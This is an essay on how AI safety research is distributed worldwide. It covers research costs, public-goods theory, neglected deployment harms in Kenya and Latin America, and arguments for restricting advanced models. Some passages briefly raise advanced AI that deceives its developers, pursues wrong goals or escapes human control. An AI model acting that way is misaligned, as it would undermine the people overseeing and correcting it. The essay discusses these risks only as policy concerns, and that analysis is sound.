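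Many useful tests need only the access in the first row, through an application programming interface (API), which lets a program send questions to the model and collect the answers. Developers offered 45 of the 95 notable models of 2025 this way. The cost depends mainly on how much text the model reads and writes, so a hundred short questions cost very little. Tests of AI agents cost more because an agent may take dozens of steps to complete one task. The company can also change the model halfway through a study or close an account whose questions look like an attack.

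Researchers need a model's parameters to study its internal workings, so most of those outside the developer have to use open-weight models. Interpretability researchers record the numbers a model computes as it runs and look for patterns, such as one that appears when a request is harmful. The first obstacle is memory. Each parameter usually takes two bytes, so a model with 8 billion parameters takes 16 gigabytes and fits on one good graphics card. A model with a trillion parameters, about the size of the largest models with published parameter counts, takes 2,000 gigabytes. The parameters alone would fill 25 H100 chips with 80 gigabytes each. Compressing the model reduces the number of chips needed but can slightly change its behaviour.

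Older chips are good enough for much of this work. The OECD now rates the V100 as capable of fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further. Many countries in the Oxford team's Compute South therefore already had chips that researchers could use to study small open-weight models. Findings about a small model may not hold for a frontier model, but researchers can develop a method on a small model and ask a developer to try it on a frontier model.

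Training a model from scratch is much more expensive. To test whether removing texts about dangerous viruses from the training data makes a model safer, researchers need to train one model with those texts and another without them. Training takes roughly six calculations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word), so training a model with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²⁰ calculations. One H100 running at 400 trillion calculations a second would finish in three and a half days, for about $170 at a rental price of $2 an hour.

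Making the model 70 times larger and training it on 70 times more text would take 70 × 70, or 4,900, times as much computation. This would take one chip 47 years, or a thousand chips 17 days at a cost of about $800,000. The researchers would have to pay that for each of the two models, and again for every repeat. Very few universities could afford this, even in rich countries, although a university in almost any country could afford the small version of the experiment.

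Money cannot solve every access problem. Developers did not release the training code for 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025, and they made it fully open for only four. Stanford HAI argues that this makes it harder for outsiders to reproduce results and check safety claims. A government with its own supercomputer would face the same difficulty with a closed model, because it would still lack the model's parameters.

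Most of this research can be done on chips in another country. A researcher in Dhaka can rent a GPU in Singapore, and the short network delay does not affect the experiment. Having to pay in dollars, or being refused by the provider, is a more likely obstacle. Some research does need local chips. For example, a team that wants to test a medical model on real patient records may not be allowed to send those records abroad. According to Stanford HAI, governments in sub-Saharan Africa had adopted 71 measures by 2024 that require data to stay in the country or restrict its transfer. If a country has such a rule and no suitable chips, the team may have to use invented records, which can hide the errors it is looking for.

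Researchers far from the frontier companies can therefore find many failures in finished models, often cheaply, and can study small models in depth. They can rarely test whether training a frontier model differently would have prevented a failure, because they would need the developer's help or a budget close to the developer's own.

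## The view that safe frontier models protect everyone

People far from the frontier companies can rarely influence how those companies train their models. On one view, they lose little protection as a result, because the safeguards that developers build into a model protect people in every country, including people who never use it. This matters most for catastrophes. For example, a safeguard that stops someone from starting a pandemic with a model's help protects every country from that pandemic.

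The view assumes that the worst dangers come from a small number of models, so that an extra researcher where those models are built does more good, even for people in Lagos, than an extra researcher in Lagos would. It doesn't require frontier safety work to prevent every harm. Whether the view is right depends on how one country's safety work combines with another's, a problem economists have studied for vaccines, peacekeeping and the climate.

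### Three ways that efforts combine

Economists call a benefit a public good if one person's use of it leaves no less for others and nobody can shut others out. Scott Barrett gives the example of star-gazing in the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006). One person's view of a meteor shower takes nothing from another's, and dimmer street lights improve the view for everyone nearby. A global public good, such as a stable climate, benefits people in every country. A club good also leaves no less for others when one person uses it, but its owner can shut people out, as the publisher of an academic journal can.

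Public goods tend to be in short supply because everyone has a reason to free-ride, which means letting someone else pay. A national government can deal with this by taxing people. There is no world government to tax countries, so global public goods depend on voluntary contributions from them.

In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer compared different ways in which contributions to a public good can combine. Under the standard rule, summation, the contributions add up. Under the best-shot rule, only the largest contribution counts. Under the weakest-link rule, only the smallest counts, which Hirshleifer (1985), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, wrote as X = min xᵢ, where xᵢ is each member's contribution and X is what the whole community gets.

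Barrett applied these rules to countries in his 2007 book *Why Cooperate?*, and Resources' *Why We Need to Focus on Global Public Goods* summarizes the argument. One country could deflect an asteroid and save everyone, so asteroid defence is a best-shot good. Smallpox eradication was a weakest-link good because every country had to eliminate the disease, including Somalia, which had the last endemic case in 1977. Slowing climate change depends on the sum of all countries' emissions.

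Suppose three countries make safety efforts of 9, 3 and 1, and a donor can pay for 2 more units in one of them.

| Where the 2 units go | Efforts | Best shot | Weakest link | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 9, 3, 1 | 9 | 1 | 13 |
| Leading country | 11, 3, 1 | 11 | 1 | 15 |
| Middle country | 9, 5, 1 | 9 | 1 | 15 |
| Last country | 9, 3, 3 | 9 | 3 | 15 |

The extra units raise the best-shot outcome by 2 only if they go to the leading country, and the weakest-link outcome by 2 only if they go to the last country. In the middle country they change neither. If efforts add up, the outcome is the same wherever the units go.

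Helping a small country catch up is a very slow way to improve a best-shot good, because the last country would have to add more than 8 units before anyone gained. Weakest-link goods become harder to improve once the last country has caught up with the middle one, because both then have to do more before anyone gains again.

Many real cases are less extreme than Hirshleifer's two rules. *Weak Links, Good Shots* treats those rules as the ends of a range that also includes "weaker-link" goods, where small contributions matter most but larger ones still help, and "better-shot" goods, where large contributions matter most but smaller ones still help.

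### Which rule fits which safety task

*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) applies the three rules to AI. Its sixteen co-authors work at Oxford, the Carnegie Endowment, the Chinese organisation Concordia AI and elsewhere. Its example of a best-shot good is a breakthrough in formal verification, which means mathematically proving that a system meets its specification. Common standards for safety assessment need contributions from many countries, partly so that developers can't escape them by moving. Basic monitoring is a weakest-link good because unsafe development in any country could endanger all others.

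An alignment method, a way to make a model pursue the goals its developers intend, starts as a best-shot good because only one team has to discover it. Polio vaccines were similar, in that researchers in the United States developed them and the whole world now uses them. But every frontier developer then has to adopt the alignment method. If four do and a fifth doesn't, the fifth company's model can still cause the catastrophe. Adoption is therefore a weakest-link good among a few companies, nearly all of them in two countries. This still mostly fits the view, since more safety researchers in Lagos would do little to persuade the fifth company.

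Writing a patch for shared software is also a best-shot good, because one correct repair can serve every user of the program, whether a person or a model such as Claude Mythos found the flaw. But somebody has to install the patch on each computer. A clinic that never installs it mainly endangers itself, though attackers can also use its computers to reach other organisations, so installation is partly a weaker-link good.

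The weakest-link rule applies much more strictly to controlling dangerous open-weight releases. Nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it, so one careless release can undo the restraint of every other developer. For now, the developers who could release the most capable models are mainly in the United States and China. If dangerous capabilities become cheaper to build, developers in more countries will be able to make such a release, and safety work at today's leading companies will address a smaller share of the risk.

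The view applies least well to detecting local misuse. In the East African mobile-money scams that the United Nations panel described, the victims depend on their own banks, phone companies and police. A company in California can supply a tool that recognises the scam, but someone in Nairobi has to freeze the account. Countries can improve their protection by sharing reports of new scams, but each still depends mostly on its own effort.

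### Who calls AI safety a global public good

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, adopted the phrase "global public good" in Venice in September 2024. The participants included the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao and Geoffrey Hinton and the governance scholars Xue Lan and Gillian Hadfield, according to the organisers' announcement, *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024). IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) argues that loss of control over advanced AI, or malicious use of it, could be catastrophic for all of humanity. It concludes that, because the risk is global, countries must recognise AI safety as a global public good and work towards governing the risk together.

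Everyone would benefit from avoiding a global risk, but that doesn't mean everyone can use the research that helps to avoid it.

The scientists made three main proposals. Governments should agree on how to prepare for emergencies, including when to report incidents and what to do after a severe one. Developers should have to present a safety case, a detailed argument that a system is safe, before deploying a model above certain capability thresholds. New international funds should pay for research on safety and on verification, which lets one state check what a developer or another state claims about a model. These funds should grow to a significant fraction of the world's spending on AI research and development.

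The Venice group still wanted the research done around the world rather than concentrated in a few countries, with money from many governments and philanthropists, so that it would be independent. Their case is strong for verification, because a government has little reason to trust a test that only its rival can run, however good the rival's scientists are.

Blomquist and colleagues show that other groups use the phrase for different things. A Chinese report released in Shanghai in July 2024 applies it to the ability to govern AI. The Manhattan Declaration, which 21 researchers and policy specialists signed that September, applies it to scientific understanding of AI. The same month, a United Nations advisory body argued that pooling scientific knowledge works best at the global level, but also proposed a network and a fund to build capacity in countries that have little. At a workshop in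 Beijing that December, participants from several countries worked on ITIF's *Statement on Enhancing International Collaboration on Open-Source AI Safety* (2024), which argues that countries competing for leadership in AI don't have to compete over the foundations of safety.

The term "global public good" can be applied too broadly. In a review of Barrett's book, Anomaly (2009) objects to its treatment of human rights protection as a global public good, and argues that the idea works best for outcomes that people recognise as beneficial whatever their moral views. Preventing an AI-assisted pandemic easily meets that standard, but a chatbot's rules about religion or politics don't, because people in different countries want different rules and a developer can't supply one version that benefits them all.

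### The case for putting researchers together

If a discovery anywhere helps everyone, it makes sense to do the research wherever it is most likely to succeed. Some projects also need a minimum amount of effort. Suppose a new method takes 12 units of effort on a single project. The three countries in the example, with 9, 3 and 1 units, would each fail alone but could succeed by combining their 13 units.

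Safety researchers already gather in a few places for the mentors and the access to developers. Both also make their work more efficient, as do shared tools. An experienced researcher can advise several newcomers in the same building, and they can learn from each other's failed experiments, which people seldom publish. Once a team has paid to develop software for examining a model's internal workings, each new colleague can use it at almost no extra cost.

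*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) uses similar reasoning to propose an international Safety Project. The project would give its researchers exceptional computing power, engineers and access to models, which would attract people who would not otherwise work on safety. The paper says membership should eventually be broad. The project would publish its safety findings and could license commercially valuable inventions to member states at affordable prices.

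European countries set up the CERN physics laboratory under a 1953 treaty and pay for it jointly. Barrett doubts that any one of them would have found it worthwhile to build alone. Researchers can therefore gather in one place without one country owning the results. The efficiency argument supports having a few large centres, but not having American companies own them all.

Concentrating researchers can also reduce the variety of their ideas. If five teams work independently and each has a 20% chance of finding a method, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 67%. If all five share the same mistaken assumption, they will probably all fail. In much of alignment research, nobody knows which approach will work, so separate centres are worth some lost efficiency.

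### Results that others cannot use

Some safety research is closer to a club good than a public good, because a company can keep a training method secret or patent it. Blomquist and colleagues expect such restrictions to be temporary in many cases, because researchers in the field have usually shared their papers and code. They also think governments have a reason to keep results at home, because safety research often makes models more capable. Understanding a model's internal workings better, for instance, can help engineers both supervise the model and build a more powerful one. A government that fears a rival's AI may not want to share that knowledge.

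Defenders of the view can reply that a secret method still makes the product safer for everyone who uses it, just as good brakes protect a passenger who has never seen their design. Blomquist and colleagues draw a similar distinction between safety, which can be a public good, and the tools that produce it, which may not be.

The reply works for harms to the company's own customers but much less well for catastrophes. A secret method does not make a rival's model safer, and an accident with that model could hurt everyone, including the more careful company's customers. Secrecy therefore does the most damage in catastrophic cases, which are the ones the view mainly relies on.

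Developers could reduce the problem by publishing safety methods and keeping other commercial knowledge private. Blomquist and colleagues think this is feasible for test procedures, tools that detect harmful content, incident response plans, and shutdown mechanisms. It is harder for alignment research, which may be the most valuable to share. For sensitive results, they suggest sharing through trusted intermediaries or disclosing the results without technical details.

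### Who has a reason to pay

Hirshleifer's theory predicts that free-riding will be worst for best-shot goods, because if someone else is going to make the largest contribution, a smaller one adds nothing. Under the weakest-link rule, by contrast, a member who contributes less than the others immediately reduces what everyone gets, including that member. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested the theory in experiments where people chose in turn, and the results strongly supported it. Concentrating safety research is efficient because only the largest contribution counts, but this also gives everyone else a reason not to help pay for it.

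The world can get a best-shot good if one country would benefit enough to pay for it alone. Suppose a safety method costs 10 and is worth 12 to the United States, 5 to India and 2 to Kenya. The United States gains by paying the whole cost, and the other two benefit for free. If the method costs 15, the total benefit of 19 still exceeds the cost, but no country would pay for it alone.

Polio threatened Americans, so it was in their interest to pay for a vaccine, and an American charity funded the research behind both main vaccines. Many tropical diseases did not threaten rich countries, and Barrett cites an estimate that in 2000 only 10% of global research funds went to the 90% of the disease burden that affects the world's poorest people. A safeguard against biological weapons is like the polio vaccine because Americans need it as much as anyone, whereas fixing a failure that occurs only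 in Yoruba is more like developing a vaccine for a tropical disease.

Even a very large benefit doesn't guarantee that countries will pay. Smallpox eradication needed about $98 million in international assistance and saved the world an estimated $1.35 billion a year. The United States alone saved about $150 million a year, more than the entire assistance budget. Yet countries gave little beyond what the World Health Organization required, and the campaign nearly failed.

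Companies may also lack the incentive to invest enough in safety. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) models one company that supplies a language model and several firms that build competing products on it. Competition generally makes the product firms invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit, but the supplier may invest too little because it doesn't receive the full value of the safety it creates. This is a mathematical model, not a measurement of real companies, but it suggests underinvestment by the supplier, whose safety work the view relies on most. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about exploratory safety research, because the developer pays a large upfront cost and competitors can use much of what it learns.

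Defenders can answer that developers and their governments have strong reasons to avoid a catastrophe, since they would suffer from it too. For the same reason, Barrett is confident that the world would find the money to deflect an asteroid. But in his example everyone knows that the asteroid is coming and roughly when, while governments and companies disagree about how likely an AI catastrophe is. A developer that delays a model to make it safer may also lose customers to one that doesn't, whereas a country loses nothing to its rivals by deflecting an asteroid.

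Weak incentives for safety research are a reason to fund more of it, not to move it to another country. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) proposes that developers choose safety projects to support and that the government add money under a formula called quadratic finance. The formula sets a project's total funding by adding the square roots of the contributions and squaring the result. If ten developers give $1 million each, the project receives $100 million, including $90 million from the government. If one developer gives $10 million, the government adds nothing. Public funds therefore go to work that many developers find useful. The scheme could correct much of the underinvestment in research that developers share, but a hospital in Kenya would have no say in which projects receive money.

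Countries can gain a good deal from research they don't fund. Barrett cites a 1997 estimate that research and development in industrial countries may have raised output in developing countries by about $22 billion in one year, almost half of what developing countries received in official aid. The estimate covers research of every kind and is weak evidence about AI safety in particular, but it supports the general claim that useful knowledge spreads.

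Blomquist and colleagues warn that calling AI safety a global public good can blur who is responsible for it. If everyone is responsible, the developers and governments with the most power over frontier models have an excuse to do less. Poorer countries may also face costly rules for a danger they did little to create. Climate negotiators met the same objection and adopted the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities", under which all countries have duties, but different ones. A similar principle for frontier AI would put most of the cost on the countries whose companies build the models.

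## The view that a concentrated field overlooks harms elsewhere

Even if the countries that build frontier models paid the whole cost of making them safe, they would still choose which dangers to work on. Critics argue that the people who fund and do safety research decide what counts as a safety problem, and that they leave out harms common in other countries. The field could solve every problem it works on and still not help a farmer whom an algorithm overcharges for health insurance.

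### Who decides what counts as a safety problem

Part of the argument is that researchers tend to study harms they can see and have data on. Safety institutes then test for those harms and funders pay for more work on them, while a harm that nobody has measured looks rare. Costa Rica's science minister made a similar point at the United Nations' first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026, saying that concentrating AI infrastructure also concentrates the evidence about its risks. A delegate from Pakistan said that a small group of countries and companies was writing the safety standards.

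Orembo, who reports both remarks, serves on the committee developing Kenya's AI policy. Orembo argues that safety institutes give too much weight to model risks and too little to deployment risks, while accepting that the dangers they test for are legitimate concerns. But where public institutions have few resources, livelihoods are already under threat from more ordinary systems, such as an automated welfare system that allows no appeal or a digital identity scheme that nobody can really refuse. Tests of frontier models also rarely include the languages in which machine translation has turned "antibiotics" into "insecticides", an example Orembo takes from the United Nations panel.

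*Whose Safety?* (2026) reports that, of 2,182 AI safety papers, 37% describe no harm at all and none names Black communities. The share that mentions harm to people stayed near 11% while the field grew more than thirtyfold. Researchers have studied harms to Black people in health care, hiring and speech recognition, but they mostly call the problem bias and publish the work as ethics.

In the same count, only 28 papers, or 1.3%, address catastrophic risk, so work on catastrophes is not crowding other harms out of the literature. Most safety papers are about the model itself, such as ways to attack it or get around its refusals. A better defence against such attacks could help stop both a bioweapon and a mobile-money scam, even if the paper mentions neither. The label "safety" matters most where it decides who gets money or access. Some safety institutes can examine a company's models before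 release, but Amnesty International could not get access to a welfare system it tried to audit in the Indian state of Telangana.

### Few audits for many systems

In *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026) describe the Telangana case and try to count the audits that did succeed. They define an audit as a structured, independent examination of a particular system, in use or close to it, that produces documented findings. They found fewer than twenty published audits and assessments in ten years across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and Southeast Asia, or ten to fifteen under the strictest definition. They found no fully published audit of a deployed system in sub-Saharan Africa, Southeast Asia or the Caribbean.

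Researchers have listed 234 algorithms in Latin America's public sector, but often nobody outside the government knows whether a given system is still running. Britain, by comparison, had 524 firms selling AI assurance in 2024.

Safety institutes are unlikely to close this gap. According to Galdon Clavell and Magaard, the institutes have an average budget of about $10 million and a few dozen staff each, and none has a mandate to monitor systems already in use. Institutes in rich countries have the same limits, but those countries also have other forms of scrutiny.

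Galdon Clavell and Magaard work for Eticas, which sells audits through its commercial arm and would gain if funders or governments required more of them. Eticas also carried out much of the work they describe. Their count could have missed audits published in languages or places they did not search, but the gap is so large that a few missing audits would hardly change it.

### A model that scores children

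One Eticas audit concerns a Latin American country that Galdon Clavell and Magaard do not name. An international institution funded a system to help the country's child-protection offices decide which children to check on first. Its developers worked with an academic centre on another continent. The model combines 280 pieces of information from seven government sources, including school and criminal records, and covers 3.9 million children. Each month it produces lists for local offices in the pilot areas, suggesting alerts for the 5% of children with the highest scores.

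The developers wanted to predict which children would suffer serious violations of their rights, but no database records that directly. They tried five substitutes and chose the one the model could predict best, which was entry into a programme that separates a child from the family. Many abused children never enter such a programme, because the agency has no room, a judge decides against it or nobody reports the case. The model therefore finds children who resemble the agency's past cases and can miss the kinds of children the agency has always missed.

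The model's accuracy also sounded better than it was. The developers reported an area under the ROC curve of 0.94, which means that 94% of the time the model ranks a random child whom the state later separated from their family above a random child who was not separated. But only about 3 children in 1,000 are separated, and at the threshold for an alert the model caught only 73% of them. Among 100,000 typical children, it would flag 5,000, including about 220 of the 300 who were later separated, and miss the other 80. A caseworker who heard only the 0.94 figure might wrongly assume that a child without an alert was safe.

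The auditors also found that the developers had left 16- and 17-year-olds out of the training data, even though the system scored them every month. The developers had removed indigenous status from the data to prevent discrimination, but indigenous children still got higher risk scores. Without that information, the system's operators could not easily see the disparity.

Eticas delivered its report in March 2020, but the institutions that commissioned it never published it. Outsiders cannot tell whether anyone fixed the model, which Galdon Clavell and Magaard assume is still in use. No law required an audit or obliged the institutions to publish the findings.

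Robot Laura, a system used in Brazilian hospitals, warns staff when a patient is likely to deteriorate. By 2021 it had processed 8.6 million patient visits. An audit found that among patients aged 18 to 39, its alerts were right for 68% of the men it flagged but only 39% of the women. The system also underestimated risk most often for younger women. The Inter-American Development Bank commissioned and published the audit, so hospitals could learn which alerts to treat with caution.

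### A model that sets health premiums

Kenya's government wanted people to pay for public health insurance according to their income, but most Kenyans work informally and have no payslip. Lighthouse Reports' *How Kenya Used a Predictive Algorithm to Transfer Health Costs* (2026) describes the system the government chose in 2024. Each household answers dozens of questions about how it lives and what it owns, such as where its drinking water comes from and whether the applicant owns a bicycle. A machine-learning model uses the answers to predict the household's income, and the Social Health Authority charges a percentage of that prediction. Lighthouse Reports found that the tool has set premiums for millions of people.

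The Elephant's *Hiding Behind AI* (2026) follows Grace, a health volunteer in the Embakasi area of Nairobi who helps dozens of people register each week. Some of them feel as though they are being investigated. Registration ends with a figure for what the household must pay that year.

The journalists' audit found that the system appears to overcharge more than half of poor households and to underestimate the incomes of wealthier ones, according to iAfrica. For two farmers, it predicted twice their actual income. Errors in this direction are common when a model predicts income from weak clues. If a bicycle and a water tap are only weakly related to earnings, the model will predict an income close to the average, which is too high for the poor and too low for the rich. iAfrica reports that earlier schemes of this kind had error rates of 82% in Indonesia and 90% in Rwanda in identifying the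 intended beneficiaries.

The government knew of the problem before the launch. Mukami, Kirigia and colleagues report that consultants had called the prediction method essentially unfixable, and that experts in Kenya and at international organisations had advised against using it. In *Poverty is a social issue, not a mathematical problem*, Maritim, Mbau and colleagues also found that people involved in Kenya's health programmes feared the method would exclude people in need and miss what local communities mean by poverty. After the investigation came out, the authority explained how it calculates contributions, according to People Daily's *SHA responds to Africa Uncensored exposé over varying charges and salary deductions*.

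Neither the Kenyan system nor the child-welfare model is a frontier model, so a safety institute that tests only frontier models would never examine them. But in both cases somebody found the faults. The commissioning institutions kept one report secret, and the Kenyan government went ahead despite the warnings. More research would not have been enough without a duty to publish the findings or someone with the power to stop the system.

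Galdon Clavell and Magaard think funders could create that duty. They estimate that organisations spend $350 million to $600 million a year on AI for development, most of it through about a dozen institutions, and they know of no major funder that makes independent evaluation a condition of its grants or loans. They argue that skills and cost are smaller obstacles than the lack of such a requirement. Eticas carried out thirteen lighter assessments in Africa and the Asia-Pacific region with a German development agency, and in every case it found risks the developers could reduce. For example, it advised a Ugandan project that estimates coffee yields to include more women in its data and to remove farmers' names before publishing any of the data. Teams that followed such advice received no certificate, contract or extra funding for doing so.

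### The risks in the African agenda

*Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* gives a fuller list of the risks its contributors want safety work to cover. They take their three main categories from the 2025 *International AI Safety Report* and explain why particular risks could be worse in Africa, but they do not rank the risks.

| Category | Risk | Why it could be worse in Africa |
|---|---|---|
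| Malicious use | Fake election content and manipulation of opinion | Fragile democratic institutions and heavy use of social media |
| Malicious use | Surveillance | Many leaders have a poor record of tolerating opposition |
| Malicious use | Fraud and cybercrime | Weak enforcement of data-protection laws and a fast-growing financial technology sector |
| Malfunction | Unreliable or biased systems | Mostly Western training data, little local data and power cuts |
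| Systemic | Job losses | Reliance on outsourced office work that AI can automate |
| Systemic | Electronic waste and water use | Informal recycling and scarce fresh water |

The agenda also treats dependence on American and Chinese technology companies as a safety risk, because foreign governments may be able to obtain the data those companies hold.

The evidence for these risks varies. OpenAI banned the accounts of a group that had used ChatGPT to write comments and articles about Ghana's presidential election, but the ban does not show that the group changed any votes. Ugandan police said facial-recognition cameras had helped them arrest more than 836 suspects, while activists feared the police would also use the cameras against the opposition. Reliability problems are easier to show, since a diagnostic tool fails when the power goes out.

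Much of this list overlaps with the frontier agenda, which also covers cybercrime and the use of AI by terrorists. The two differ most clearly on loss of control. The African agenda includes the phrase in a heading, but the text beneath it is about drones, mercenaries and armed groups and doesn't mention a model escaping human control. Okolo and Raji explain that the African Union's own AI strategy divides the risks differently, into environmental, system-level and structural risks and risks to African values. The last group includes misinformation and the loss of indigenous knowledge.

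### Disagreement among writers on the Global South

Some of those most worried about the Global South think it pays too little attention to advanced AI. Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024), in *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, argue that a general concern about AI "will not suffice". By highly capable AI they mean systems that can do economically valuable mental work at least as well as people, with little supervision. They expect such systems to be especially harmful where institutions are weak, and give six reasons for concern:

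- Companies in rich countries could automate work that they now send abroad, and cheap labour would lose much of its value in trade.
- Autonomous weapons could make wars easier to start and more destructive, and most armed conflicts are in Africa, Asia and the Middle East.
- Rulers could monitor opponents constantly, and an AI system is less likely than a soldier to refuse an order out of conscience.
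- People could be easier to manipulate in countries where trust in AI is high and education levels are lower.
- Systems trained mostly on Western data and judgements could push other cultures further aside.
- A system that pursues the wrong goals could kill a very large number of people, wherever it was built.

Abungu and colleagues cite surveys that show higher trust in AI in countries such as India and Brazil, and a study that links more education with less belief in scientific misinformation. Neither shows that Indians or Brazilians are easier for an AI system to manipulate. The argument about trade is stronger, because many poorer countries sell cheap labour to richer ones, and the African agenda makes a similar point about call centres.

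Abungu and colleagues also doubt that a country could protect itself through its own laws. People could reach a banned model through a virtual private network, which hides where they are, and the data centres that run it could be abroad. They therefore want governments in the Global South to form coalitions and put pressure on the leading companies and Western governments while the technology is still being developed.

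Orembo worries that countries will coordinate their tests before they have agreed what safety means, and so spread the same blind spots everywhere. Orembo wants to broaden the definition first, while Abungu and colleagues think it urgent to influence the most advanced systems before they arrive. But Abungu also contributed to the African agenda, so these are not two separate camps. A small team in Nairobi or Accra still has to decide how to spend its time. Work on surveillance or job losses would serve both priorities, but a team that audits a welfare system cannot spend the same month studying how an advanced model might deceive its developers.

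### What African governments put first

If foreign researchers and funders were the only cause of the neglect, one might expect African governments to give these harms much more attention than outsiders do. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (Iluobe and Selvan, 2026) examines 35 speeches, press releases and public statements issued by ten African governments and the African Union between 2023 and 2026. It also examines AI strategies and policy frameworks from thirteen countries and the African Union.

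The researchers read every document in full and coded it by hand, because the texts were too few and too varied for statistical software. They judged each strategy on its general tone, its emphasis on development, its attention to safety, and how specific its plans were for carrying out and enforcing policy. They sorted the speeches by whether a government mainly promoted AI, stressed responsible use, or tried to balance the two.

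All fourteen strategies put a high emphasis on development. Their attention to safety varied widely.

| Attention to safety in the strategy | Countries and bodies |
|---|---|
| High | Morocco, Nigeria |
| Medium to high | Ethiopia, Ghana, Kenya, Rwanda, African Union |
| Medium | South Africa |
| Low | Benin, Côte d'Ivoire, Egypt, Mauritania, Senegal, Zambia |

When governments discussed safety, they mostly wrote about disinformation, privacy, biased algorithms, cybersecurity and jobs. They gave little attention to what Iluobe and Selvan call structural risks, which include the concentration of power in a few companies or states and advanced systems that pursue harmful goals. African governments therefore do not seem to have copied the frontier agenda. Their concerns are closer to Orembo's, but almost half of the thirteen countries wrote little even about those.

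Two readers assigned these ratings using their own judgement, and they do not report how often they agreed. They also left out some statements because of language and translation problems, and they warn that strategies often promise more than a government can deliver. Ethiopia's strategy scored medium to high on safety, but its speeches scored low. Kenya scored well on both but still launched the health-premium model against expert advice.

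Other evidence also suggests that governments' own choices matter. The Global Index on Responsible AI, which the African agenda cites, found any activity on AI safety, accuracy or reliability in only 11 of 41 African countries, although its data end in 2023. Brazil plans to spend about $4.25 billion on AI by 2028, but less than 0.5% of that (at most about $21 million) on oversight and governance, according to Galdon Clavell and Magaard.

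A government that lacks money for clinics and electricity may have good reasons to give safety a lower priority. Iluobe and Selvan accept this only in part, because disinformation and the misuse of surveillance are already causing harm. They also cite research showing that large technology companies influence which issues governments treat as important, so a government's priorities may not be entirely its own. Documents cannot show how much of the neglect comes from a government's priorities and how much from exclusion. But for systems a government chooses and runs itself, its own priorities probably explain much of the neglect. Exclusion better explains faults inside foreign models, which the government can neither inspect nor repair.

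### Whether this is a job for safety research

A common objection is that ordinary regulation should handle deployment harms. Countries already have laws on discrimination, consumer protection, medical products and privacy, and people can see that a poor family is paying too much for insurance without understanding how a frontier model works internally. Few people can test whether a model would help build a bioweapon, and moving them to welfare systems would waste their skills. Iluobe and Selvan partly agree. They think domestic regulation and cooperation from companies can in principle deal with near-term harms, but that structural risks need international action.

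Ordinary law can sometimes check harmful uses of AI. Police in Buenos Aires were allowed to use facial recognition only to look for people on a list of fugitives. Two civil-society groups, ODIA and CELS, took the matter to court, and in 2022 court-appointed technical experts found that the system had searched for more than 15,000 people who were not on the list. The court declared the system unconstitutional. Many African countries also have relevant laws. According to the African agenda, 36 have data-protection laws and 39 have laws on cybersecurity or cybercrime.

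The reply is that laws, like the transparency reports Orembo discusses, do little where courts and regulators are weak. In December 2024, Abungu and colleagues knew of no regulator in the Global South that had investigated the use of AI. Rich countries also have trouble enforcing their laws. New York City requires employers to publish yearly bias audits of their hiring algorithms, but Galdon Clavell and Magaard report that fewer than 5% of covered employers did so.

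Weak regulation is a good reason to strengthen regulators, but it doesn't by itself make every harmful system a problem for safety researchers. A regulator or court needed the power to stop the launch of the Kenyan premiums, and an auditor of the child-welfare model needed to be free to publish. Statisticians and lawyers can do most of that work, and a safety institute with a few dozen staff would have to give up other work to take it on.

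The objection is much weaker when the fault lies in a general-purpose model. If a chatbot confuses antibiotics with insecticides in a language its developer never tested, a health regulator can ban it from clinics, but only the developer can retrain the model to fix the error. Safety researchers already find and report such faults in English, so extending the work to other languages requires more data and speakers of those languages rather than a new definition of safety.

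## The dispute over restricting powerful AI or spreading it

A country that depends on a foreign developer to fix a faulty chatbot could build its own model, or download one that its engineers can change. But a model that can find flaws in a hospital's software can also help someone attack the hospital, so some people want very few organisations to hold the most capable models. Others think it is more dangerous for most of the world to depend on those few organisations.

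### The case for few holders

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, compare advanced AI to nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI. Their case for non-proliferation, which means keeping a dangerous technology from spreading, goes roughly like this:

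1. Capable AI could let a small group make a biological weapon or attack a power grid, which until now only powerful states could do.
2. The threat of retaliation restrains governments but works poorly on terrorists, so governments have to keep the capability itself away from them.
3. What a model can do depends mainly on computing power, and only a few companies can make the chips.
4. Governments can therefore track the chips, while developers guard their models against theft and stop customers from misusing them.

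Anyone selling an advanced chip would need a licence that names the chip, the buyer and any planned transfer. Inspectors would visit data centres to check that the chips were still there. The chips could also determine which country they are in by measuring how long signals take to arrive from several known places, and shut down if someone had smuggled them abroad.

One theft can be enough to spread a dangerous model, since thieves can copy the file as often as they like. The risk therefore grows with the number of organisations that hold such a model. If each independently has a 5% chance of losing it to thieves in a given year, the chance of at least one theft that year is about 19% with four organisations and about 64% with twenty. Newer holders may also have weaker security than the first ones.

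Hendrycks and colleagues oppose leaving powerful AI with a single holder, though. They expect rivals to sabotage any state's attempt to gain sole control of AI far more capable than people, and they think the threat of sabotage could restrain every state. This works only if the states behave rationally and can watch each other's projects, which is easier when there are few of them.

The proposal defines "rogue actors" as terrorist groups and small pariah states. Kenya and Brazil are neither, so both could buy chips under licence. But somebody has to decide who gets a licence, and the proposal would build on the existing American export-control agency. The proposal also suggests chips that need periodic authorisation to keep working. Even after paying for such chips, a data centre in Nairobi would depend on whoever renewed the authorisation.

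The Carnegie Endowment (2026) makes a different case for keeping the lead in a limited group of countries. It wants a broad coalition of democracies to outcompete authoritarian states at every stage of the AI supply chain, so that the "center of gravity" stays in the democratic world. This would include more countries than a purely American lead, but only those that count as democracies and can attract data centres.

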